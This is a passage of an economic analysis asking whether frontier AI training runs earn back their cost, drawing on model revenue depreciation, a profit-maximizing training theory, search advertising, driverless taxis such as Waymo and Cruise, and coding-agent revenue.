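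This is evidence against the suggestion, made by both Altman and Amodei, that each model already earns back its own cost. It isn't conclusive, because choosing which four months of R&D to charge to GPT-5 is fairly arbitrary.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

The break-even rule also assumes that a model earns the same amount every month until the firm replaces it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tested this with weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026. They followed each model version from four weeks after its release, when customers had had time to adopt it. A leading version typically lost half its share of market revenue within the next 12 weeks and about 96% within a year.

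Developers keep a model version available for a median of 16 months, close to the 18 months assumed above. But a version earns 88% of its lifetime marketplace revenue before its developer announces its retirement, which happens after a median of 11 months.

A model version can lose market share without losing revenue. OpenRouter's paid market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so the version's revenue hardly changed. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, which grew more slowly, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

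Zhang and colleagues turned this decline into a payback rule. At the large developers' rates of revenue growth, a model earns as much over its life as it would in six to eight months at its early rate. To recover its development cost at a 60% margin, its revenue must reach a yearly rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost within about a month of launch. For a $10 billion model, that is $26 billion to $31 billion a year, well over twice what the simple rule requires.

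This is probably too strict for a firm as a whole. Large companies with contracts and tested software switch models more slowly than customers on OpenRouter, who can switch by changing one line of text. A firm also reuses its data, methods and infrastructure for its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than any single version's share of revenue falls.

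### The comparison is with not training

A new model's earnings should be compared with what the firm would earn if it stopped training, not with its present revenue, which wouldn't stay the same. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if a leading developer released nothing new while its rivals carried on, it would keep only about 13% of its share after a year.

A $10 billion model can pay for itself even if it brings no growth. Suppose a firm earns $20 billion a year and expects the new model only to keep revenue at that level. If the firm lost customers at the rate above in a market of constant size, its revenue without the new model would average about $6 billion a year over 18 months. The model's incremental revenue is therefore about $14 billion a year, and the run is worth paying for. If customers left at half that speed, the incremental revenue would be just under $10 billion a year,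 and the run would not quite pay for itself.

The answer also depends on what rivals do. If every developer of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the same example, the new model would then be worth only about $6 billion a year.

A firm can also make the opposite mistake and credit a new model with too much revenue, because some of its customers will have moved from the firm's older model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Across leading versions, Zhang and colleagues attribute between a tenth and a third of the lost share to the same developer's newer models, and most of the rest to rivals.

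Revenue may also grow because more people are discovering what existing models can do. You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. A firm should leave that growth out of the new model's incremental revenue, but it has to estimate the amount because it can't observe what revenue would have been without the model.

### The most profitable run

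A run can pay for itself and still be too large. Suppose a $1 billion run would bring in $3 billion of gross profit and a $10 billion run would bring in $11 billion. Both would pay for themselves, but the larger one would cost $9 billion more and bring in only $8 billion more, so the firm would do better with the smaller run.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, May 2026) analyzes how large a training run should be to maximize profit for a firm with no competitors. The firm chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and how many tokens to sell.

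The first part of the theory gives the model's quality, q. With n parameters and d training tokens,

q = min(a·n^α, b·d^β)

Here a and b measure how efficiently the firm's methods use parameters and data. The exponents α and β, both about 0.3, come from scaling laws. The smaller of the two terms sets the quality, so adding only parameters or only data does not raise it. If the firm increases both in proportion, ten times the compute raises quality by about 41%, and a hundred times doubles it.

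The second part describes the customers. Each has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. A law firm, for example, might pay nothing for a model that gets one citation in ten wrong and a lot for one that gets one in a thousand wrong. As quality rises, the model passes more of these thresholds. Hao and Merrill assume that the density of customers at each threshold is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ). Adding up all the customers whose thresholds the model has passed gives

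f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ, or ln q when γ = 0

The parameter γ (gamma) controls how quickly customers run out as quality rises. The table shows how much f increases when quality doubles from 10 to 20, and again from 20 to 40. Each doubling takes about a hundred times more compute.

| γ | f(q) | Increase from q = 10 to 20 | Increase from q = 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | q − 1 | 10 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 2(√q − 1) | 2.6 | 3.7 |
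| 0 | ln q | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 − 1/q | 0.05 | 0.025 |

At γ = −1, each extra unit of quality is worth the same. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality is worth the same, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. At γ = 1, most possible customers have already joined, and further improvements bring in very little.

The third part sets the price. If the firm sells t tokens, it can charge ω·f(q) − δ·t for each one. The firm can charge more for a better model, but it has to lower the price to sell more tokens. The constants ω and δ set the strength of these two effects.

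Finally, there are the costs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, and inference about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token sold. If a dollar buys E FLOP, the firm's profit is

profit = ω·t·f(q) − δ·t² − (6nd + 2nt)/E

For any given model, the firm can work out the best number of tokens to sell. Substituting that number into the formula leaves

profit = (ω·f(q) − 2n/E)² / 4δ − 6nd/E

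The first term is gross profit and the second is the cost of training. The firm should make the model larger until the last dollar it spends on training adds exactly one dollar of gross profit.

If the cost of compute is the firm's only constraint, better chips make larger runs worthwhile. Hao and Merrill prove upper limits on how fast the best training budget can grow as E increases. When chips do twice as much work per dollar, the limit on the budget doubles at γ = 0 and rises about 3.6-fold at γ = −1.

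If the firm has run out of training data, the best budget instead falls as chips improve, because a larger model is no use without more data and better chips only make the same run cheaper. The best budget is then proportional to the square of the available data, divided by E. With a fixed supply of data and chips that improve by 37% a year, it would fall by 27% a year.

### Is spending growing too fast?

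Hao and Merrill compared their limits with figures that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Training compute was growing fivefold a year, chips were doing 1.37 times more work per dollar each year, and better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. From these figures they calculated that the best training budget could grow by at most 7.59 times a year at γ = −1 and 4.11 times at γ = 0. (Their formula with α = 0.3 actually gives 8.6 at γ = −1, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

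Fivefold growth lies between these limits. Hao and Merrill concluded that training is growing faster than is profitable if γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default. This growth would be profitable only if γ were about −0.77 or lower, meaning that extra quality loses hardly any of its value as models improve.

This comparison appears to mix two units. The theory defines the training budget as 6nd/E, which is in dollars, but the fivefold growth is in FLOP, and Hao and Merrill do not convert it. Dividing by the improvement in chips gives growth of about 3.6 times a year (5 / 1.37), close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports separately. Because 3.6 is below the 4.11 limit, the conclusion at γ = 0 reverses, and spending is no longer growing too fast by this test.

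But 4.11 is only an upper limit, and growth below it can still be unprofitable. Hao and Merrill say that tighter limits may be possible. Their general formula gives a limit close to 1.37 as γ approaches zero, which suggests that 4.11 is far too high.

The profit formula can give the best budget directly if the cost of inference is small enough to ignore, as it becomes in the theory when chips get very efficient. For γ between −1 and 0 and a model of high quality, gross profit is then proportional to n^(−2αγ), while the cost of training is proportional to n². At the best size, a 1% larger model must add as much gross profit as cost, which gives

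training budget = −α × γ × gross profit

At γ = −1, the firm should spend about 30% of its gross profit on training. With Hao and Merrill's figures for chips and methods, the best budget grows about 5.5 times a year at γ = −1 and hardly at all at γ = 0. Actual spending growth of 3.6 times a year matches the growth of the best budget when γ is about −0.8. With two corrections, Hao and Merrill's theory therefore still leads to nearly their original conclusion, that spending growth is profitable only if the value of extra quality barely diminishes.

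The same formula casts doubt on Patel's self-financing loop. If chips and methods stay the same, ten times the compute only doubles gross profit, even at γ = −1. A tenfold rise in gross profit would require a γ of about −3.3, far outside the range Hao and Merrill consider. In their theory, budgets grow steadily only if chips and methods keep improving.

If chips stopped improving, fivefold growth in compute would also mean fivefold growth in cost. Hao and Merrill find that this would exceed even their most generous limit of 4.66. If data were the constraint instead, fivefold growth in compute would be justified only if the supply of useful data grew about 2.2-fold each year.

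The theory behind these results assumes a single firm, so no rival can take its customers if it stops training or force it to cut prices. It also treats data as free and leaves out the cost of experiments and salaries. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $0.5 billion, or roughly 30% of that year's $1.6 billion gross profit, which is the theory's maximum share at γ = −1. But OpenAI's total R&D compute bill was about three times its gross profit.

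The theory also keeps ω and δ fixed, so it leaves out growth from new customers hearing about AI. But the market has been growing very fast. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. As long as gross profit grows at least 3.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest run can also grow 3.5-fold a year without taking a larger share of that profit, whatever the value of γ.

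### Does better quality become more or less valuable?

Hao and Merrill make the usual economic assumption that each extra unit of quality is worth no more than the one before. Altman (2025) argued nearly the opposite in his blog post *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

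The argument works if both claims are true. Suppose each extra unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. Value would keep pace with cost if it also rose tenfold with each unit. If value grows super-exponentially, the multiple itself keeps rising, perhaps from five to ten to twenty, so value eventually grows faster than cost. But Altman did not say how he measured intelligence or value, and Hao and Merrill object that the claim does not seem well defined. Altman also had an obvious interest in persuading investors that it was true.

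Even if Altman is right about the value to society, his firm may not capture much of it. In the same post, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell more slowly, by 71% a year, or more than threefold. Customers keep much of the benefit when prices fall this quickly.

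The best evidence for rising value is that revenue has grown much faster than models' measured ability. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026, so similar gains on the index came with larger and larger gains in revenue. But a point on the index is an arbitrary unit, and some of the revenue growth came from people adopting models that already existed.

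You and Bye suggest another explanation, which fits Hao and Merrill's idea of thresholds better than either smooth curve does. Revenue jumped after ChatGPT made language models useful to the public, then grew more slowly in 2024. Growth sped up again after coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for many more customers around the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses GPT-4.5 as an example of how scaling may not bring a proportionate economic return. If many customers have thresholds at about the same level, two equally large improvements can earn very different amounts, depending on whether they cross that level.

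## What have better search and self-driving cars returned?

Shulman mentioned both search and self-driving cars when he discussed what might pay for larger training runs. Each small improvement to a search engine can bring in slightly more users and advertising revenue, but a self-driving car earns nothing from driverless rides until it is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver.

### What a point of the search market is worth

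The talk of a billion dollars per percentage point, which Shulman repeated to Patel in June 2023, probably goes back to Microsoft's call with investors that February. Microsoft had just announced a version of its search engine, Bing, that used a new OpenAI model to write answers. In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows, devices and search, called each percentage point of market share gained in search advertising "a $2 billion revenue opportunity". Advertisers had spent over $500 billion online in 2022, about 40% of it on search, so one percent of search spending was about $2 billion.

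That is twice the figure Shulman had heard. It also measures revenue rather than profit, and it is a share of advertisers' spending, which can differ from a share of searches because a search for car insurance attracts far more advertising than a search for the capital of Peru.

A point worth $2 billion a year contributes 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = $1.8 billion towards the cost of a model, assuming the 60% gross margin and 18 months of use from the break-even example above. The table shows how many points a firm would have to gain to pay for each size of run. The last column counts all of the firm's R&D compute as a cost of search, assuming OpenAI's 2024 proportions.

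| Cost of the final run | Points needed at $2 billion each | Points needed at $1 billion each | Points needed at $2 billion each, with all R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| $10 billion | 5.6 | 11 | 58 |
| $100 billion | 56 | 111 | 580 |

The argument worked easily for the models of 2023, but a $10 billion run is much harder to justify this way. Bing needed to gain less than a tenth of a point of market share to pay for a model that cost $100 million, roughly Altman's figure for GPT-4. Bing had just over 3% of the search market in early 2023 and Google had almost 93%, according to Statcounter figures in Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google*. Bing would have had to almost triple its share to pay for a $10 billion run, and overtake Google to pay for a $100 billion one.

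Google could not have gained even eight points of market share, so a better model was valuable mostly because it could help Google keep share it might otherwise lose.

### What an AI answer costs

On the same call, Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked about the cost of serving these answers. Altman had spoken of a couple of cents per query, and people were making about 10 billion searches a day. At two cents each, AI answers to all of them would have cost $73 billion a year. Search advertising brought in about 5.5 cents per search ($200 billion divided by 3.65 trillion searches), so the answers would have used more than a third of the revenue. If Bing handled 3% of the searches, its answers would have cost about $2.2 billion a year, slightly more than one percentage point of market share would bring in.

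Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that each new user would add to gross profit even at the higher cost. On these averages she was right, because a new search would bring in 5.5 cents and cost two cents. But searches by existing Bing users also became more expensive, without automatically earning more. Ockenden expected Microsoft to make up for this with more relevant advertisements. Users might see fewer of them, but advertisers would pay more for each one.

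Hood also expected the cost per search to fall, and it almost certainly has. If it fell by 71% a year, the rate Zhang and colleagues found for a fixed level of capability on OpenRouter, two cents would shrink to less than a tenth of a cent in two and a half years. Some of that saving will have gone into better models and longer exchanges. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, are about three times longer than traditional searches.

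### Bing gained a point, and Google's revenue grew anyway

By 2025, Bing had about 4% of the world search market and Google about 90%, according to Statcounter. Bing had gained about one percentage point, which was worth around $2 billion a year if its share of search advertising rose by the same amount. That would be enough to pay for a $1 billion training run but far too little for a $10 billion one.

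Bing might well have gained some of that percentage point without AI answers. Microsoft told investors in February 2023 that its Edge browser, which steers people towards Bing, had already gained share for seven quarters in a row. Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising, after payments to partners, had grown by more than 10% in each of the previous eight quarters.

Google lost a few points of search market share but still earned far more from search than before. Its search business looked stagnant in early 2023, when quarterly revenue was about $40 billion, only 1.87% higher than a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft and Google show resilience in adapting to a slower short-term economy*. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports search revenue of $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is an annualized increase of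 about $92 billion, worth 46 points of market share at Microsoft's valuation. The growth came from a larger market, which changes in market share don't measure.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, reported that search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025 (*Q4 earnings call*), 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). He attributes much of this growth to AI. He said that people loved AI Mode and AI Overviews, the written summaries above ordinary results, and were coming back to search more.

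Search revenue also grows when people shop online more or advertisers have more to spend, so AI can't account for the whole $92 billion increase. The increase is measured from an unusually weak quarter, when growth was 1.87%, down from 24% a year earlier. But AI would only have to account for about an eighth of the increase to supply the $11 billion a year that a $10 billion model needs.

### Revenue gained and revenue defended

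In the third quarter of 2026, growth in search revenue slowed to 12%, although queries grew at their fastest rate in five years. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, cites a filing Alphabet published with its results. Users clicked on 8% more ads than a year earlier and advertisers paid 4% more per click, which together give the 12% rise (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Over the first nine months of the year, clicks grew 11% and prices also rose 4%, so the slowdown came from weaker growth in clicks.

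Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said AI Mode caused the shortfall because its searches earn less than ordinary ones. He added that most AI Mode queries are ones people would not otherwise have made on Google. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), which quotes his remarks from *The Register*, reports that Google had shown advertisements in AI Mode only in the United States until that week, when it extended them worldwide. Some of the shortfall may therefore be temporary.

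Whether AI Mode raises or lowers revenue depends on both of Schindler's points. Suppose that out of every 100 AI Mode queries, 60 are new and 40 replace ordinary searches. Google loses the revenue from 40 ordinary searches and gains the revenue from 100 AI Mode queries, so its revenue rises if an AI Mode query earns more than 40% as much as an ordinary search. If only 51 are new, the threshold is 49%. Google has not published what an AI Mode query earns. The calculation also assumes that the 40 replaced searches were of average value and that the users would otherwise have stayed with Google. If they would have gone to ChatGPT instead, Google lost no search revenue by answering their queries in AI Mode.

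Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% on 29 October after the news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). The company lost $482 billion in market value, nearly fifty times the cost of a $10 billion run. That loss is a poor measure of what AI Mode cost in one quarter, because it reflects what investors expect of search over many years and perhaps also their worry about Alphabet's spending.

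The average price of a click on an advertisement rose, and it would probably be falling if advertisers were leaving in large numbers. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, nevertheless argues that AI answers are ruining the advertising business, since users who get an answer at the top of the page have no reason to scroll down to the advertisements. One marketer had cut a client's monthly budget for search advertising from $2,000 to $500. Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, reported that a study tracking over 1,000 users found that Google now sends fewer clicks to websites.

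Landymore's other evidence is that search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. That happened because revenue from Alphabet's cloud business, which rents out computing and AI models, rose 103% to $30.7 billion. If cloud revenue had not grown, search would have made up about 57% of the total, slightly more than the year before.

It is harder to estimate how much search revenue Google would have lost without AI answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that by July 2025 consumer users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. Of these, 24% sought information, up from 14% a year earlier, which works out to roughly 600 million questions a day. Google was then handling more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, so these questions equaled 4% to 5% of its searches. Many of them would never have become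 searches, and the rest probably included few of the shopping searches that earn Google most of its money.

Google's search revenue is about $253 billion a year. A $10 billion model that prevents the loss of 4.4% of that saves $11 billion a year and pays for itself. A loss of that size is quite plausible when rivals offer a good alternative, so Google's leading position makes the run easy to defend as insurance. A $100 billion model would have to prevent a loss of 44%, and a loss that large within the life of a single model is hard to believe.

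In these figures, search alone has to cover the cost of the whole model, but no large firm needs it to. Google uses its Gemini models in search, sells them through its cloud, and offers them in an app that has a billion users, Xinhua reports. Hood made the same point about Microsoft in 2023. She said that because every product ran on a common platform, predicting which one would bring in the money mattered less than it had in the move to cloud computing a decade earlier.

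Alphabet's operating income rose by about $9.4 billion from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, and its cloud business contributed $7.5 billion of that. Search gave Google a strong reason to train good models and the profits to pay for them, but renting out chips and models has lately added more to its profits than AI answers have.

### The driving threshold

Shulman used self-driving cars as an example of a product with a "very high quality threshold". He told Patel that if a driverless car has ten or a hundred times as many accidents as a human driver, insurance will cost more than the firm saves in wages. He treated the insurance bill as a measure of how willing people would be to ride in the car.

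The argument is easy to write down. Let w be the driver's wage per mile, i the cost of insuring a human driver per mile, and k the car's accident rate as a multiple of the human rate. If insurance costs rise in proportion to accidents, replacing the driver saves

w − (k − 1) × i

per mile. The saving is positive only if k is less than 1 + w/i.

Suppose a driver earns $25 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time, and insurance costs 30 cents per mile. The driver's wage is then $1.67 per mile.

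| Accident rate compared with a human | Wage saved per mile | Change in insurance per mile | Net saving per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | $1.67 | +$29.70 | −$28.03 |
| 10 times as high | $1.67 | +$2.70 | −$1.03 |
| The same | $1.67 | none | $1.67 |
| A tenth as high | $1.67 | −$0.27 | $1.94 |

Cutting a self-driving car's accident rate from a hundred times the human rate to ten times would greatly reduce its hypothetical insurance cost, but it earns nothing because no sensible firm would run the service at either level. The next tenfold improvement, to the human rate, makes the business possible, and the one after that adds only 27 cents per mile. A firm that pays for larger training runs to improve its cars could therefore see no return from several runs and then a very large return from one.

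With these numbers, the car would break even at 6.6 times the human accident rate. Regulators are unlikely to allow that, so the law sets a stricter threshold than insurance does. In a 2021 online discussion with the AI researcher Yudkowsky, Shulman said regulators had been keen to permit self-driving cars with "humanlike accident rates", but he thought Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had not yet reached them. He put the value of driving at hundreds of billions of dollars.

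### Waymo is past the threshold and still loses money

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The best evidence on Shulman's threshold comes from insurance claims. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, counted the liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips. There were nine for property damage and two for injuries, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers in the same places. Waymo's claim rate was therefore around a tenth of the human rate, as in the last row of the table above.

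Waymo employees wrote the study with researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, and two injury claims are very few to base a rate on. A later Waymo study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo has since passed 300 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

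Once Waymo's cars were safe enough, the business grew quickly. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By the end of October it operated in 15 American cities. It completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*), though other causes may have contributed.

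Waymo has not become profitable. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that also sells internet services. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million, up 8% from a year earlier, and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion. Waymo has to buy and maintain cars and open depots in new cities long before those cities bring in much money. Its cars also drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two.

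This is far from enough to pay for a large training run. At an average fare of $20, a $10 billion model that needs $11 billion of revenue a year would require roughly 10.7 million extra rides a week, thirty times what Waymo provided in California in September. That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the 60% margin of a software business, which a taxi service is unlikely to earn.

Waymo depends instead on investors who expect it to become much larger. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed another $5 billion in its first debt financing. The $21 billion total is more than forty times the cost of Grok 4's final training run. Waymo said the money would pay for expansion in the United States and abroad.

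A safety threshold can also apply separately to each kind of road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Its cars could still use city streets, but long trips, which are often the most valuable, take much longer without freeways.

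### Cruise and Tesla

In 2016, General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco company developing driverless taxis. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It kept some of the technology for driver assistance, but the taxi business never earned a profit. In search, by contrast, a firm that spends too much on a mediocre model at least keeps some of the customers the model attracts.

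Tesla earned money from driving technology before its cars could drive alone. It sells a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. In 2025 it charged American owners $99 a month for the system. As with search, small improvements can have value, because a customer may pay for a system that needs slightly less correction. But the system saves no wages, so it captures only a small part of what Shulman thought driving was worth.

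Tesla has also spent far more on compute for driving than most carmakers. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in April 2024 that it would spend about $10 billion that year on AI training and inference, with the inference spending going mainly to the computers in its cars. By the end of 2024 it had installed a cluster of about 50,000 H100 chips in Texas. At the earlier figure of $50,000 per chip for a complete campus, that would cost about $2.5 billion. Tesla told investors in January 2026 that it expected capital expenditure of more than $20 billion for the year, though this also covers factories and robots.

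Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, nearly five years after Waymo's in Phoenix, with a Tesla employee monitoring the car from the passenger seat. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in the car. Despite its large computing cluster, Tesla did not reach driverless service before Waymo. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, because Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps.

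### Did larger general models solve driving?

The dates suggest that Waymo's driverless service did not depend on the largest AI training runs. When it opened to the public in 2020, the most expensive language model was GPT-3, which had nothing to do with driving. Waymo reached that point with specialised models, expensive sensors and more than a decade of testing, and Alphabet paid for most of that work out of its advertising profits.

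Driving models do improve with more compute. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained a family of models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how vehicles and pedestrians would move and to plan the car's own path. The models' error fell as a power of compute, as it does for language models. The larger models also did better in closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car's decisions affect what happens next. These tests matter because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly.

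The best way to use more compute was to increase the size of the model 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, on a logarithmic scale. If compute is proportional to size times data, ten times the compute should go into a model about four times as large, trained on about 2.5 times as much driving (10^0.6 and 10^0.4). Waymo can easily collect that much. It adds about 50 million driverless miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 2.5 million hours, five times the data in the study. Data on rare and dangerous events is scarce, because even a large fleet seldom encounters them.

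This scaling law gives a driving company a reason to train larger driving models, but it isn't evidence that driving could pay for ever larger general models. A car also has to run its model on board and react within a fraction of a second, which limits the model's size. The study found that a small model making several attempts could match a larger one, but only up to a point.

General models may help with the rare events, since they have learned about burning vehicles and hand-painted detour signs from text and pictures. Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo (2024) tested this in *EMMA*, which adapts Google's Gemini to turn camera images directly into a driving path. The model did very well on standard planning tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation, so it was a research project and did not replace the system in Waymo's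 taxis. In December 2025 Waymo described a newer system in which a component trained with Gemini helps the car interpret rare and complicated scenes.

If general models do help, the return could be large even while Waymo loses money. A model that raised Waymo's $126 billion valuation by 8% would be worth about $10 billion to the company's owners. Alphabet would get that benefit at little extra cost from a Gemini model it was training anyway for search and the cloud. The freeway ban suggests the benefit is still limited, because a model with broad knowledge ought to help most in irregular scenes such as construction zones.

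## What has automating software engineering returned?

Shulman also expected automating software engineering to help pay for larger training runs, and it has brought in far more money than driverless taxis. By September 2026 businesses were spending $34.0 billion a year on AI coding products, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. The best-selling products are coding agents, led by Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

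### Why an unreliable agent can save money

A coding agent can be worth paying for even if it often fails, because its failures, unlike a self-driving car's, do little harm and are fairly easy to detect. Programmers have clear tasks, existing code and automated tests, as DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) points out, so they can check an agent's work more easily than most office workers can. The tests also supply the checkable answers needed for reinforcement learning.

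Suppose a task would take an engineer two hours at $100 an hour, and an attempt by an agent costs $5. If the attempt fails, the engineer does the task by hand. Let h be the cost of doing it by hand ($200), a the cost of the attempt, r the cost of reviewing it, and p the agent's chance of success. An engineer who reviews every attempt saves money on average if

p > (a + r) / h

If automated tests reject the failures at no cost, the engineer reviews only the successes, and the condition becomes

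p > a / (h − r)

| Time to review an attempt | Success rate needed without tests | Success rate needed with tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 19% | 3% |
| 60 minutes | 53% | 5% |
| 100 minutes | 86% | 15% |

Real tests miss some faults, so the true thresholds lie between the values in the two columns. But even without tests, an agent that succeeds one time in four is worth trying on tasks that are quick to review. As the model improves, the agent becomes worth trying on more tasks, so revenue can grow long before it replaces anyone.

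The possible market is also large. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million US software developers in 2024, with median pay of about $133,000, so their wages total roughly $225 billion a year. Other countries together have several times as many developers, mostly at lower wages. By the earlier break-even calculation, a $10 billion model needs $11 billion a year in extra revenue, which is about 5% of the US total, and a $100 billion model would need about half of that total.

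Another reason for AI developers to start with coding is that they employ many programmers themselves. A better coding model can make their research cheaper or faster even before they sell the model.

### What the coding products earn

Menlo estimates that Claude Code and Codex together earned about $1 billion a year in 2025 and $24.0 billion by September 2026. The rest of the coding market, led by independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition, grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion. Menlo combined a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers with its own market analysis. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

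Another venture-capital firm, a16z, found that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, still led among large companies. Menlo estimates that established software companies get only 4% of coding revenue. Both could be right if many companies have Copilot but spend much more on the newer agents.

At a 60% gross margin, $24.0 billion a year in coding revenue yields about $21.6 billion in gross profit over 18 months, enough to pay for two $10 billion final runs. If that profit also had to cover all the experiments, and spending were split between experiments and final runs as it was at OpenAI in 2024, only about $2 billion would be left for final runs, shared between two companies.

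Anthropic's total revenue rose even faster, but much of it came from other products. The figures below are run rates, which typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. The totals up to May are Anthropic's own, collected by Willison (2026), and the July total is from You and Bye. Anthropic's last published figure for Claude Code is from February because, according to FutureSearch, its October filing for a stock-market listing (S-1) gave no revenue by product. The later Claude Code figures are estimates by the data firm TickerTrends, reported by DoNews.

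| Date | Anthropic, all products | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | about $1.2 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | over $2.5 billion |
| Around the start of April 2026 | over $30 billion | over $6 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | $10 billion to $14 billion |
| End of July 2026 | about $65 billion | about $14.4 billion |

The figure for the end of 2025 follows from Anthropic's statement, which Willison quotes, that Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026. On these numbers, Claude Code accounts for roughly $9 billion to $13 billion, or a quarter to a third, of the $38 billion that Anthropic added between the end of 2025 and May. That is about what a $10 billion final run needs.

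Coding's real contribution is probably larger, because Cursor and other coding companies also buy access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic counts those sales separately. Office workers who don't write code spend little by comparison, averaging under $75 a month according to the S-1, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth also points to coding. On OpenRouter, traffic from agents tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly over the following months.

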